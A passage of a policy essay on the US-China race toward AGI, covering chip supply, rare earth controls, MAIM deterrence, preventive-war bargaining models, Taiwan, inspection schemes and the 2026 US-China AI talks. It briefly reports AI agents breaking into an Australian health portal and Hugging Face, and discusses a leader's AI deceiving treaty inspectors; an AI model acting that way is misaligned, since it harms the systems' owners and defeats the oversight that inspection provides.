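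A Chinese crash programme might therefore cut several months from the American lead by pooling its companies' chips, then progress only as fast as the chip supply allowed. The United States could respond by pooling its own companies' chips, and it has far more of them.

Washington might find it hard to tell how well the programme was going. Chinese companies now publish detailed papers and release many of their best models, but a government that saw AGI as a weapon would probably stop them from doing either. Epoch AI, CAISI and AISI all test released models, so without new releases the United States would lose its best measure of the lead.

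#### Rare earths and other minerals

China has already used its control of minerals to retaliate over chips. According to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), China restricted sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, a move widely seen as a response to President Biden's tighter chip controls. These materials are used in semiconductors and weapons. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, Beijing began requiring licences to export seven rare earth elements.

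China went further that October. It added five more elements to its export controls and, for the first time, claimed control over goods that foreign companies make with Chinese rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The United States has long applied a similar rule to semiconductors. China can make such demands because it mines about 60% of the world's rare earths and refines 91%, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in Fitzgerald (2026), *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*.

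China suspended the October controls for a year after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* describes the extension as part of negotiations over an enduring trade deal. Two weeks later China extended the suspension of its gallium, germanium and antimony ban to 27 January. It still bans exports of these minerals for American military use, VOA reports. The April 2025 licences also remain in force, covering dysprosium and terbium, which are used in the powerful magnets in missiles and electric cars.

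The dispute now directly involves the American lead in AI. Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026) quotes a UBS bank analyst as saying that Beijing has warned of countermeasures if Washington goes ahead with limits on Chinese access to AI chips in overseas data centres. Both suspensions end before the November chip rule's mid-February deadline for existing data centres.

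China might win concessions from Washington by withholding minerals, although doing so would not itself improve Chinese models. If Washington dropped the November rule, China would keep its rented chips, and losing them might set it back about five months. The concession could therefore be worth nearly as much as the whole lead measured in 2026.

A long embargo would cost China export sales and encourage other countries to build their own mines and refineries, much as American controls encouraged China to make its own chips. Trump said in November that the United States would catch up with China in rare earths within ten months. Freedom Bunker calls this too optimistic, since China also makes 94% of the world's rare earth magnets. China can probably use the threat of an embargo for several more years, but each use gives customers more reason to find other suppliers.

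#### A bloc around open models

China could also make an American lead less useful by getting much of the world to rely on Chinese AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI. Chinese companies already offer an alternative by letting people download their models for free.

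Graylin writes that in the 150 or so partner countries of China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme, these models are becoming the usual basis for "sovereign AI", systems that a government can run and control itself. People have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times and made over 180,000 new versions of them. As Chinese chips improve, the companies plan to sell complete packages of chips and models abroad.

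China can respond this way at little expense because the companies have their own reasons to do it. Alibaba releases models to bring customers to its cloud service, while DeepSeek wants to attract researchers. Both give up some revenue, and people inside Alibaba disagree about how much to give away.

Open models do little to close the gap at the frontier, since American companies can study and use them too. Releasing them also conflicts with keeping a crash programme secret. Beijing could keep the best models to itself and let companies release older ones, but foreign users might turn to American models if those were much better.

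### Sabotage and MAIM

Unlike the responses above, sabotage would attack the American programme itself. Chinese agents or hackers could damage a data centre's power or cooling, corrupt a training run, or delete important files. If nobody traced the damage to China, Beijing would face few consequences. But the sabotage might not gain China much time. The Stuxnet computer worm, the best-known case of such sabotage, broke about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Iran kept enriching uranium.

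Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang think the threat of sabotage can keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they named their theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state's bid for AI dominance threatens every other state, because everyone is in danger if it loses control of its AI, and it can dominate the rest if it keeps control. Other states therefore have good reason to stop the project, and data centres are large and vulnerable enough for them to do so.

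In this theory, a threatened state would begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks if that failed, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. Because each government can foresee this, neither should attempt an all-out bid for dominance. The three claim that MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers, so nobody would have to negotiate it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that mutual deterrence would have the advantage of slowing both sides down, whereas a race makes both speed up.

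If MAIM works, no country will reach Gwern's missing third step, because its rivals will stop it first. IAPS divides this prediction into claims about China's fear, its willingness to act, and America's willingness to back down. The prediction holds only if all of these claims are true and China can also detect a dangerous project, reach it, say clearly what would provoke an attack, and keep the conflict from escalating out of control.

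Some detection looks possible, since China can watch data centres from space and probably steal information from the companies. But even if China knew what a company's latest model could do, it might not know how close the company was to superintelligence. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

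The same essay argues that there is no obvious threshold for an attack, because AI improves through many small steps rather than an unmistakable event like a nuclear test. If China acted early, it might start a war over a system that was only better at programming. If it waited for certainty, the AI might already be good enough to protect itself. A vague threshold is also a poor deterrent, because American officials wouldn't know which step to avoid.

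The biggest difficulty may be reaching the targets. According to the RAND essay, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hackers could reach more of them, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect AI-driven surveillance and better computer security to make covert sabotage harder. If only missiles could still stop a project, the theory would lose its early steps, and a threatened state would have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war. Rendall and colleagues cite several writers who disagree about whether cyberattacks could stop a project, including David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In his 2025 essay, *Refining MAIM*, Abecassis looks for changes that would let the proposal meet the conditions for deterrence.

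Controlling escalation would be difficult even if the attack worked. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller notes that a victim may not know who carried out a cyberattack, an assassination or an act of sabotage. That protects a covert attacker from retaliation, but Washington might also blame the wrong country or treat an accident as an attack. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably won't work. Rendall and colleagues cite them in support of a basic objection to MAIM, that a state would hardly go to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless.

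The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weak because mutual assured destruction threatens an aggressor with losing far more than it could gain, while a country that defies MAIM may lose little more than its data centres and some time. It might reasonably decide to take that chance. A Chinese threat of wider war would be more frightening but less credible. The RAND essay also warns that deterrence could fail against a country that thinks it can reach superintelligence before the attack comes, and such a country would have a reason to hurry.

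There is little sign that MAIM deters anyone today. The public spending plans of American AI companies do not suggest that the companies or the US government fear Chinese sabotage enough to slow down. Hendrycks and his colleagues could answer that ordinary commercial growth is not yet a bid for dominance. But in that case nobody has tested the theory, and it is too strong to say that MAIM already deters states.

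Other RAND work assumes that sabotage threats can't be relied on. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) assesses MAIM as part of a wider commentary on *Superintelligence Strategy*. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. This strategy does not depend on who wins the race or how fast it goes. Resilience would make Chinese sabotage less effective and so less tempting. But if Beijing thought the United States was protecting a bid for dominance, it might attack before the protection was complete.

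### An attack on data centres

Data centres have already become targets in war. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. An open attack on data centres in the United States would be far more dangerous for China.

It could reduce the lead by destroying only some of them. If American computing power doubles every year, destroying 29% of it would set the total back by six months, about the length of the lead measured in 2026. This makes a short lead tempting to attack, since a rival a few months behind needs to do much less damage to catch up than one several years behind.

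But after an attack, the United States could move its AI research to the surviving data centres and let commercial customers bear the loss. If research had used only a quarter of the computing power, it could continue at full speed even with half of the total destroyed. The companies would also keep copies of their models. China would probably have to do far more than 29% damage, and would then face retaliation against its own smaller stock of chips, or worse.

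#### The case for and against expecting one

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider what might drive a state to a preventive attack, the use of force now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. They work through three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

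The risk of a preventive attack depends heavily on what leaders believe about AGI. According to a passage from the study in *Import AI 430*, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth, a decisive military advantage and lasting gains for whoever gets it first. Clark (2025) argues that when advisers tell leaders how powerful AI might become, they help them prepare but could also persuade them to attack. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, whose own warnings about powerful AI raise the same problem.

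Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that an attack will come. Superintelligence is still a possibility, and many policymakers dismiss it as science fiction. An attacker could not be confident of eliminating the programme, and the country it attacked would have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, especially if it could see that the rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion.

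A simple calculation shows how these reasons interact. Suppose China rates American dominance as a loss of 100, believes an attack has a 30% chance of preventing it, and expects to lose 20 by attacking, including from American retaliation. If China sees a 50% chance that the American project will lead to dominance, attacking reduces its expected loss from dominance by 15 (0.5 × 0.3 × 100), which is less than the 20 it would lose by attacking. If a breakthrough raises that chance to 80%, the reduction is 24 and attacking becomes worthwhile. If better defences then cut the attack's chance of success to 20%, the reduction falls to 16 and China would hold back again. The numbers are invented, but a real government would have to make a similar comparison with very poor estimates.

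The calculation also suggests why a state might be more willing to fight for a monopoly it already has. A country with AGI knows what the technology can do, so it has less reason to dismiss a rival's project. Its AI might also help it find targets and defend against retaliation. The danger of war may therefore be greatest after the United States has taken the lead, and the United States may be the one to attack. Graylin thinks an American advantage could disappear within weeks or months unless Washington used its new, untested AI in an all-out first strike. He expects China would retaliate with devastating force even if the strike destroyed much of China's infrastructure.

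### A crisis over Taiwan

Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, including most of those that American AI companies use. China claims the island as its territory, and Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to become a war.

China could threaten the American lead without invading Taiwan. A blockade could stop the island's chip exports and cut off the energy and materials its chip factories need. Suppose the United States had ten times as much AI computing power as China, and a crisis stopped American growth while China kept doubling its own every year. China would catch up in about three years and four months. In reality, the United States could still buy some chips from factories elsewhere, including new ones in Arizona, and Chinese chipmakers might not keep up that pace. Even so, a Taiwan crisis could reduce the American advantage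 in computing power more than anything else on the list except a successful attack on American data centres.

A blockade of Taiwan would also be one of the most damaging responses for China itself. Chinese companies would lose access to the foreign chips they still smuggle, rent or buy, and Chinese exporters would probably face sanctions. If American forces came to Taiwan's defence, China would be at war with the United States. A blockade would not affect chips already in American data centres, so it would come too late to stop a project close to superintelligence.

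American policy affects how China weighs these costs. When Chinese companies depended on Taiwan's chip factories, a war that destroyed the factories would have hurt both China and the United States. Export controls have reduced China's dependence by denying it the best chips and pushing it to make its own. China therefore has less to lose if the factories stop, and the growth of American AI companies gives the United States more to lose. Beijing has many other reasons to want Taiwan and to avoid a war over it, and AI may not be the deciding factor. But if Beijing expected the United States to gain a decisive advantage, it would have less reason to delay moving against Taiwan.

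### Russia, allies and the states in between

Russia has little chance of winning a race to AGI but much to fear from one. In 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and that he did not want anyone to have a monopoly. American satellites and interceptors that threatened China's nuclear forces would also threaten Russia's, which gives Moscow a reason to help China catch up or to sabotage American projects. Moscow would have less reason to help China become dominant, since the two countries share a border of more than 4,000 kilometres.

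Russia also complicates deterrence between Washington and Beijing. If an American data centre failed after a cyberattack, Moscow would be a plausible suspect, and it might want Washington to blame Beijing. Under MAIM, the United States would then need to know which of the two nuclear powers had attacked it.

American allies would be safer in some ways if the United States won, and the United States needs their help to stay ahead. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that Chinese factories cannot buy, and Japanese and South Korean companies are also important to the chip industry. But the allies' interests differ from Washington's. Graylin says that export controls have alienated chip companies in allied countries, which lose Chinese customers. VOA reports that the American government has also just announced new tariffs on its major trading partners. An ally that expected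 the United States to use a decisive lead against it in trade disputes might do less to help create that lead.

Governments that use American AI also depend on continued access to it. According to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, Secretary of State Marco Rubio reportedly told American diplomats to play down talk of an American "tech kill switch". This suggests that foreign governments were worried enough that Washington wanted to respond. Chinese open models appeal to such governments because neither Beijing nor Washington can switch off a copy that a government runs on its own computers. These governments would still need a supplier of new chips and better models.

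States caught between the United States and China have reasons to deal with both. Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil want data centres but fall under the November chip rule. If China's October 2025 mineral controls return in January, a Malaysian company could need US permission to buy chips and China's permission to buy equipment containing Chinese rare earths.

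## Why a leader's promise of restraint is hard to believe

China would have less reason to withhold minerals, sabotage data centres or threaten Taiwan if it believed the United States would use its lead with restraint. Washington could promise this, as Aschenbrenner wants it to, but it would have to keep the promise after becoming strong enough to break it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later have the power and motive to break it.

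James Fearon, who doubts that AI will undo nuclear deterrence, described the problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). It starts from the point that war destroys things both sides value, so there should always be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. If rational leaders fight anyway, something must have kept them from reaching that settlement.

Fearon found two convincing explanations for why states go to war. One is that states hide their strength and bluff about their willingness to fight, so each can misjudge what the other will accept. Before the war of 1904, Russia refused to compromise with Japan because it thought Japan was too weak to attack. Japan could not explain how it planned to win, because revealing its plan would have helped Russia stop it. The other is the commitment problem, which can cause war even between states that know everything about each other.

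### A worked example

Suppose a leader and a rival have to divide something worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes it all, and each side loses 0.1 from the fighting. The leader would win with probability 0.5 today and 0.9 once its lead matures.

Fighting now gives each side 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 on average. A permanent even split would give each side 0.5, so both prefer that to fighting now. But once its lead matures, the leader could get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 by fighting, and it will not accept less than that in peace. The rival would then get at most 0.2. Because the rival expects this, it prefers to fight now for 0.4, even though a lasting even split would be better for both.

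The figure of 0.2 is the rival's best case, in which it makes the offers and the leader accepts anything as good as war. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) uses this setup. In Fearon's version, the leader makes the demands. With the numbers used here, it could leave the rival with nothing, because a late war would be worth nothing to the rival (0.1 − 0.1).

Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides together save by not fighting. In the example, the surplus is their combined costs of war, 0.2, and the shift is 0.4, so one side does better by attacking.

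This rule assumes that the future matters much more than the present. The leader could try to keep the peace by letting the rival have everything until the lead matures. If that period accounts for a share *w* of what the rival cares about, waiting is worth at most *w* + 0.2(1 − *w*) to the rival, which is more than 0.4 only if *w* is above a quarter. If the lead takes one year to mature and the rival cares equally about each of the next thirty, *w* is one-thirtieth, and nothing the leader can offer in that year is enough to make the rival wait.

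The result also depends on how destructive the war would be.

| War costs each side | Fighting now gives the rival | Waiting gives it at most |
|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **0.2** | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **0.3** | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| **0.5** | 0 | 0.6 |

If nuclear war would make each side lose half of what they are fighting over, each side's cost is 0.5 and the combined cost is 1. This is far more than the shift of 0.4, so the rival has nothing to gain by attacking.

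The cases in between, where war costs each side from 0.2 to 0.5 in this example, are the most interesting for American policy because peace depends on how the rival expects the leader to behave. When war costs each side 0.3, the rival gets 0.2 by fighting and could get up to 0.4 by waiting, but only if the leader is willing to leave it that much. A leader that took everything it could would leave the rival with nothing, and a rival that expected this would attack. A promise of restraint is therefore worth most in this range, provided the rival believes it.

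Fearon stresses that the rival attacks because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it does not expect to be invaded. In his example of the Gulf War, the United States did not think Iraq would ever invade it, but did not want to bargain with a country that dominated the world's oil. China could likewise fear that a much stronger America would dictate terms on Taiwan or trade without attacking.

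A leader's promise of restraint is hard to believe even when the leader means well. In 1914 Germany and Austria-Hungary feared Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise that it would not press Austria too hard in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth making. Once Russia was stronger, it would have been tempted to press Austria, and Austria would have had to give way. An American president who sincerely means to be generous faces the same difficulty, and also cannot commit the next president to restraint.

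States normally have some reason to protect their reputation for keeping their word, since breaking one deal makes it harder to get another. But Fearon compares some military situations to two gunslingers, each of whom would happily shoot the other in the back. The prospect of meeting again does not restrain them, because a dead man cannot retaliate. A decisive strategic advantage would remove the restraint in much the same way, because the state that held it would no longer need others to trust it.

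### Why analysts disagree about preventive attack

People who disagree about whether China would attack an American AGI project often put different numbers into this calculation. Katzke and Futerman, who expect an attack, assume that superintelligence would defeat even a nuclear deterrent. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post that applies Fearon's theory to AI, estimates a more than 50% chance that a country developing superintelligence alone would gain a decisive advantage.

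Such an advantage would also lower the leader's cost of fighting a later war. The rival gains by attacking now if the shift in the leader's chance of winning is larger than the rival's cost of fighting now plus the leader's cost of fighting later. If war now would cost the rival 0.4, nearly as much as the nuclear war in the table, and the leader's later cost fell to 0.05, the combined costs would be 0.45. If the leader's chance of winning later rose by 0.5, to 1, the rival would still gain by attacking. Defences that make America safer from retaliation can therefore give a rival more reason to attack early.

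Sceptics doubt that the shift will be so large, or that Chinese leaders will expect it. If the lead might never mature, the rival has to weigh the shift by its probability. In the first example, with costs of 0.1 each, the rival should attack only if it thinks the lead is more than 50% likely to mature. Most Chinese officials seem to think imminent AGI is much less likely than that, which is one reason to agree with Burdette and Demelash that preventive war is unlikely.

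Another disagreement is about escalation. Suppose each side loses 0.1 if a limited attack stays limited and 0.5 if it leads to nuclear war, and any later conflict carries the same risk. With a 20% chance of escalation, the average loss is 0.18 each, or 0.36 combined, and the attack is barely worthwhile. With a 30% chance, it is 0.22 each, or 0.44 combined, and the attack is not worthwhile. Nobody knows the real probability well enough to say whether an attack would be worthwhile.

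The example makes an attack look too attractive in one respect, because it treats war as settling the matter permanently. An attack on data centres would only delay the American project. China would suffer the losses and might face the same choice again two years later. The history is also less clear than the model. Fearon thinks fear of Russia's growth made Germany much more willing to risk war in 1914, but he doubts that it caused the war by itself.

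Powell also describes a route to war that does not require a shift in power. If a state has to keep arming to protect its share, the expense can make peace worse than fighting. A rival that holds 0.5 but spends 0.15 on arms has 0.35 left, less than the 0.4 it could get from a war that ended the contest. This is a reason to worry about strategies, like Anthropic's, in which the competition with China has no end.

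### Giving up part of the advantage

Assurance means giving a rival reason to believe that it will not be attacked or coerced if it holds back. The leader can do this most directly by giving up some of its future power. Fearon notes that a rising state can gain by doing so, because it may avoid an attack. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was expected to let its neighbours make gains too, a practice called compensation.

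In the worked example, the leader could limit its growth so that its chance of winning a war rose only to 0.7. It could then get 0.6 by fighting, so the rival could keep up to 0.4, which is as much as the rival would get by fighting now. The leader would give up half of its expected gain in strength, but it could still end with 0.6, compared with 0.4 if the rival attacked.

For the United States, this might mean letting China buy more chips or giving it access to American models before the lead matures. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, would share the benefits of superintelligence after victory is certain, when Washington could stop sharing at any time. Benefits that China already has are harder to take away, but they prevent an attack only if they also change the balance of power. China would keep any medicines or money it had received, but a dominant America could take back the same value in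 a trade dispute.

Chips affect the balance of power, but not permanently. If new chips become twice as good every two years, a chip delivered today will be a quarter as good as a new one in four years, so the United States would have to keep delivering more to China. This would also reverse the chip controls it tightened in November. Americans who believe China is racing would see the deliveries as help for the enemy.

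Transferring power also creates a commitment problem, because the recipient can use its new power to demand more or break the deal. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to demand more, and the Soviet Union invaded. Washington could similarly fear that China would use American chips to catch up and then stop cooperating.

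Powell's work suggests that small concessions are safer. If each one changes the chance of victory only slightly, states can keep adjusting without fighting. In one version of his model, where a war destroys a fifth of the prize, a single concession has to shift the chance of victory by at least 25 percentage points to cause a war. Chips suit this approach better than model weights, because a government can send them in instalments and stop if the other side cheats.

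The two countries could instead share control of computing power. For example, a data centre might run large training jobs only when both governments supplied a digital key. This needs hardware that neither side can secretly alter, an agreement on when a government may refuse its key, and coverage of nearly all the chips. Suppose the United States has ten times as much computing power as China. If each country put 90% under joint control, the United States would still have ten times as much outside the scheme. To leave equal amounts outside, the United States would have to put in 99% when China put in 90%.

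Joint control could fail if the country hosting a data centre seized it. Technicians would need time to bypass the keys, which would give the other country some warning, but the warning would help only if that country could still respond. Placing some American chips in China and some Chinese chips in the United States would give each country some of the other's chips to hold as security, but each could also seize the chips it hosts.

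### Inspection, with and without AI

Inspections work only if they have a good chance of finding a violation and leave enough time to respond. Suppose the leader needs six months to turn a secret project into a decisive advantage, and each monthly inspection has a 50% chance of finding the project. Inspectors would have a seven-in-eight chance of finding it within three months, which would leave the rival at least three months to react. If an intelligence explosion took only one month, there would be one inspection with a 50% chance of finding the project, and the rival would have no time to react even if it succeeded.

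The rival must also have a response to a broken promise that it is willing to carry out. Inspection shows whether the leader is keeping its promise but does not punish a violation. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* warns that inspection could even make an attack more likely if it revealed that the leader's AI was more advanced than the rival had thought.

AI could make inspection faster and less intrusive. Governments might let an AI inspector read a data centre's code and records, report only whether the owner had followed the rules, and then erase what it had read. This would protect the owner's secrets, and there would be enough inspectors for every site. Both governments would have to test the inspector thoroughly and confirm that each site was running the version they had tested. Even then, a hidden flaw could favour whoever built it. The leader might also use its better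 AI to deceive an inspector that the weaker country could understand and trust.

False alarms are another danger. If AI inspectors check 100 sites each month and each check has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a violation, the chance of at least one false alarm in a month is 63%. The governments would need people who could investigate quickly, or most months would bring a new reason to suspect cheating.

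The LessWrong post suggests two more ambitious uses of AI. The first is better lie detection, which might show whether leaders intend to follow the treaties they sign. This would help with bluffing but much less with the commitment problem, because a leader can be sincere today and still be strongly tempted to break the treaty in two years. The second is a superintelligence that refuses to help its own country disempower others. This would address the commitment problem directly, because a leader who gave in to the temptation would gain little without the AI's help.

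But China would have to confirm that the United States had no other powerful AI and could not retrain this one. The United States would also lose some control over an AI it could not retrain. If its makers had given it the wrong goals by mistake, they could not fix them. Making the promise more convincing to China would therefore require Americans to put more trust in the AI.

### Institutions that bind the strong

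G. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) is about what countries do with their power after winning a major war. It compares the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945. A winner can dominate the other countries, leave them to their own affairs, or join institutions that limit its own freedom, which Ikenberry calls strategic restraint.

In this bargain, weaker states get a say in decisions and some protection from domination or abandonment, so they have less reason to resist the winner. The winner gives up some short-term gains for an order that suits it and may last after its power has declined. After 1945, for example, the United States tied itself to Western Europe and Japan through alliances and economic institutions. Ikenberry thinks democracies are better placed to make such bargains because other countries can see how they reach decisions and can lobby the people who make them.

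The worked example shows roughly how strong an AI institution would have to be. Suppose the institution guarantees the rival 0.4 and leaves the leader 0.6. Once its lead matures, the leader could get 0.8 by war, so it must stand to lose more than 0.2 in other ways if it leaves the institution. It might lose allies, trade, or access to chipmaking equipment. These would be real losses for the United States today, since no American company makes the lithography machines its chip supply depends on.

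If AI and robots allowed the United States to make its own machines and run its own economy, it would need its partners less and could lose less by breaking a promise of restraint, just when that promise mattered most. The post-1945 institutions bound the United States to its allies, and a common enemy, the Soviet Union, helped hold them together. The Soviet Union, whose position was closer to China's today, stayed outside most of those institutions and relied on its own weapons. The UN Security Council included both superpowers, but each had a veto, and in 2003 the United States invaded Iraq without the Council's approval.

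American politics is a further obstacle. Woodrow Wilson negotiated the League of Nations in 1919, but the Senate kept the United States out of it. President Trump left the nuclear deal with Iran that his predecessor had made. The openness that Ikenberry values would let China see an American promise being made, but also see that the next election could undo it.

An institution for joint inspection might still be useful if it started early. If American companies had built their data centres around inspection, and allies had made their chip supplies conditional on it, a later president would find it slow and expensive to withdraw. The institution would not by itself restrain a state that already had a decisive advantage, but it might stop a state from gaining one unnoticed.

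### The talks of 2026

Almost everything the two governments did about AI in 2026 dealt with misunderstanding and accidents, not the commitment problem. After his May summit with Xi Jinping in Beijing, Trump said they had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). When asked which guardrails, he said the standard ones. The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* notes that they signed nothing.

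At the September summit in Washington, the US and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost the same except for the name. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and says both sides agreed to use Trump's term for AI, but Beijing's text calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

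The incident channel could be quite useful, because a phone call might prevent a dangerous reaction to a break-in by AI agents. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government health portal and Hugging Face. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that a similar break-in was not a deliberate attack.

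Much of the channel still has to be built. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has made clear which incidents would count or what each side would report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and they would need technical staff to run the channel.

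Fearon's work also suggests a limit on what a hotline can do. In his bargaining model, announcements made before a state decides whether to fight do not change the risk of war, because a bluffing state can make the same announcement as a sincere one. A hotline is more useful after an accident, since both sides usually want to avoid a war over one. But a government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident, so the caller would need to offer evidence, such as an agent's activity logs.

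The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the next round of talks to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Six days later, Washington announced new limits on renting chips to Chinese companies.

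Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The state-run Global Times (2026) reported that Xi called for cooperation against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Its account of the meeting mentions no pledge on military AI. Trump said that both leaders favoured guardrails, at least minimal ones. iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reported that when reporters asked what that meant, Trump answered that he and Xi had not discussed definitions.

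The next day Bessent gave CNBC a more specific account, saying the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the agreement in any written statement from the talks. By contrast, when Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments said so in their published accounts.

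Bessent's version would cover far more than nuclear weapons, but its requirements are unclear. A general who approves every target an AI suggests, with a few seconds for each, is arguably still involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

The agreement would do even less about an American lead. If the United States used superior AI to plan a disarming strike on China, the strike would comply with the agreement as long as the president gave the order. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models.

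None of these steps on AI commits either country to limits on how it uses a lead. They don't cap how far ahead a country may get, require it to admit inspectors, or guarantee anything to the country that falls behind. The talks had modest aims, so the lack of such commitments doesn't make them a failure. The Straits Times reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow, though he sees some value in the talks for building confidence.

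McGuire argues that cooperation is harder because China is close enough behind to believe that it can catch up. This bears on the commitment problem, because while China expects to catch up, it has little reason to make concessions in exchange for an American promise of restraint. If China later concludes that it can't catch up, it will badly want that promise. But the United States will by then have more power to break it, so assurance is easiest to arrange earlier, while neither side feels much need for it.

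Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has told Fox News that Xi plans to attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația de a participa* (2026) lists the main topics as deregulation, energy security and new technologies. Neither government appears to have announced an AI agreement for the summit. Putting the November understanding on military AI into a joint text would be a small step, but it would show whether Beijing agrees with Bessent's account of the conversation.

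## Who would control the lead

Private companies built and own the AI systems that put the United States ahead, although American and Chinese officials discuss AI as if each government could make promises about its country's systems. The fifth premise of the argument for racing is that the winner will control the technology and use it well, so the argument depends heavily on who the winner is. The lead could stay with the companies, pass to a few people inside a company or the government, or end up with AI systems that nobody controls.

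### What the government can make a company do

For now, AI companies make most of the decisions. Anthropic let only a small group of partners, including large technology companies and banks, use its Mythos model, and in June 2026 it added another 150 organisations, according to Fortune (2026). In effect, a private company chose which parts of the economy could first use the model to find weaknesses in their own networks. Companies also decide how well to guard their models against theft. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, want Washington to treat model security as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision.

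The president's best-known tool is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets him make companies fill defence orders before others. The first Trump administration used it during the pandemic to get ventilators from General Motors. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have turned this wartime law into a general-purpose tool for intervening in the economy. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used it to make AI developers report safety test results, but Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. In June 2026 Trump set up a review of the most capable models before release, but participation is voluntary (PPC Land, 2026).

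The Act may be more useful as a threat. In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that Pentagon leaders had discussed using it to press Nvidia to take back Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive. A Pentagon official denied that the discussions took place, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*. The law doesn't explicitly let a president choose a company's chief executive, but he could hurt Nvidia's profits by making it shift production to military projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia*. Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, and Trump said that he had personally convinced the board.

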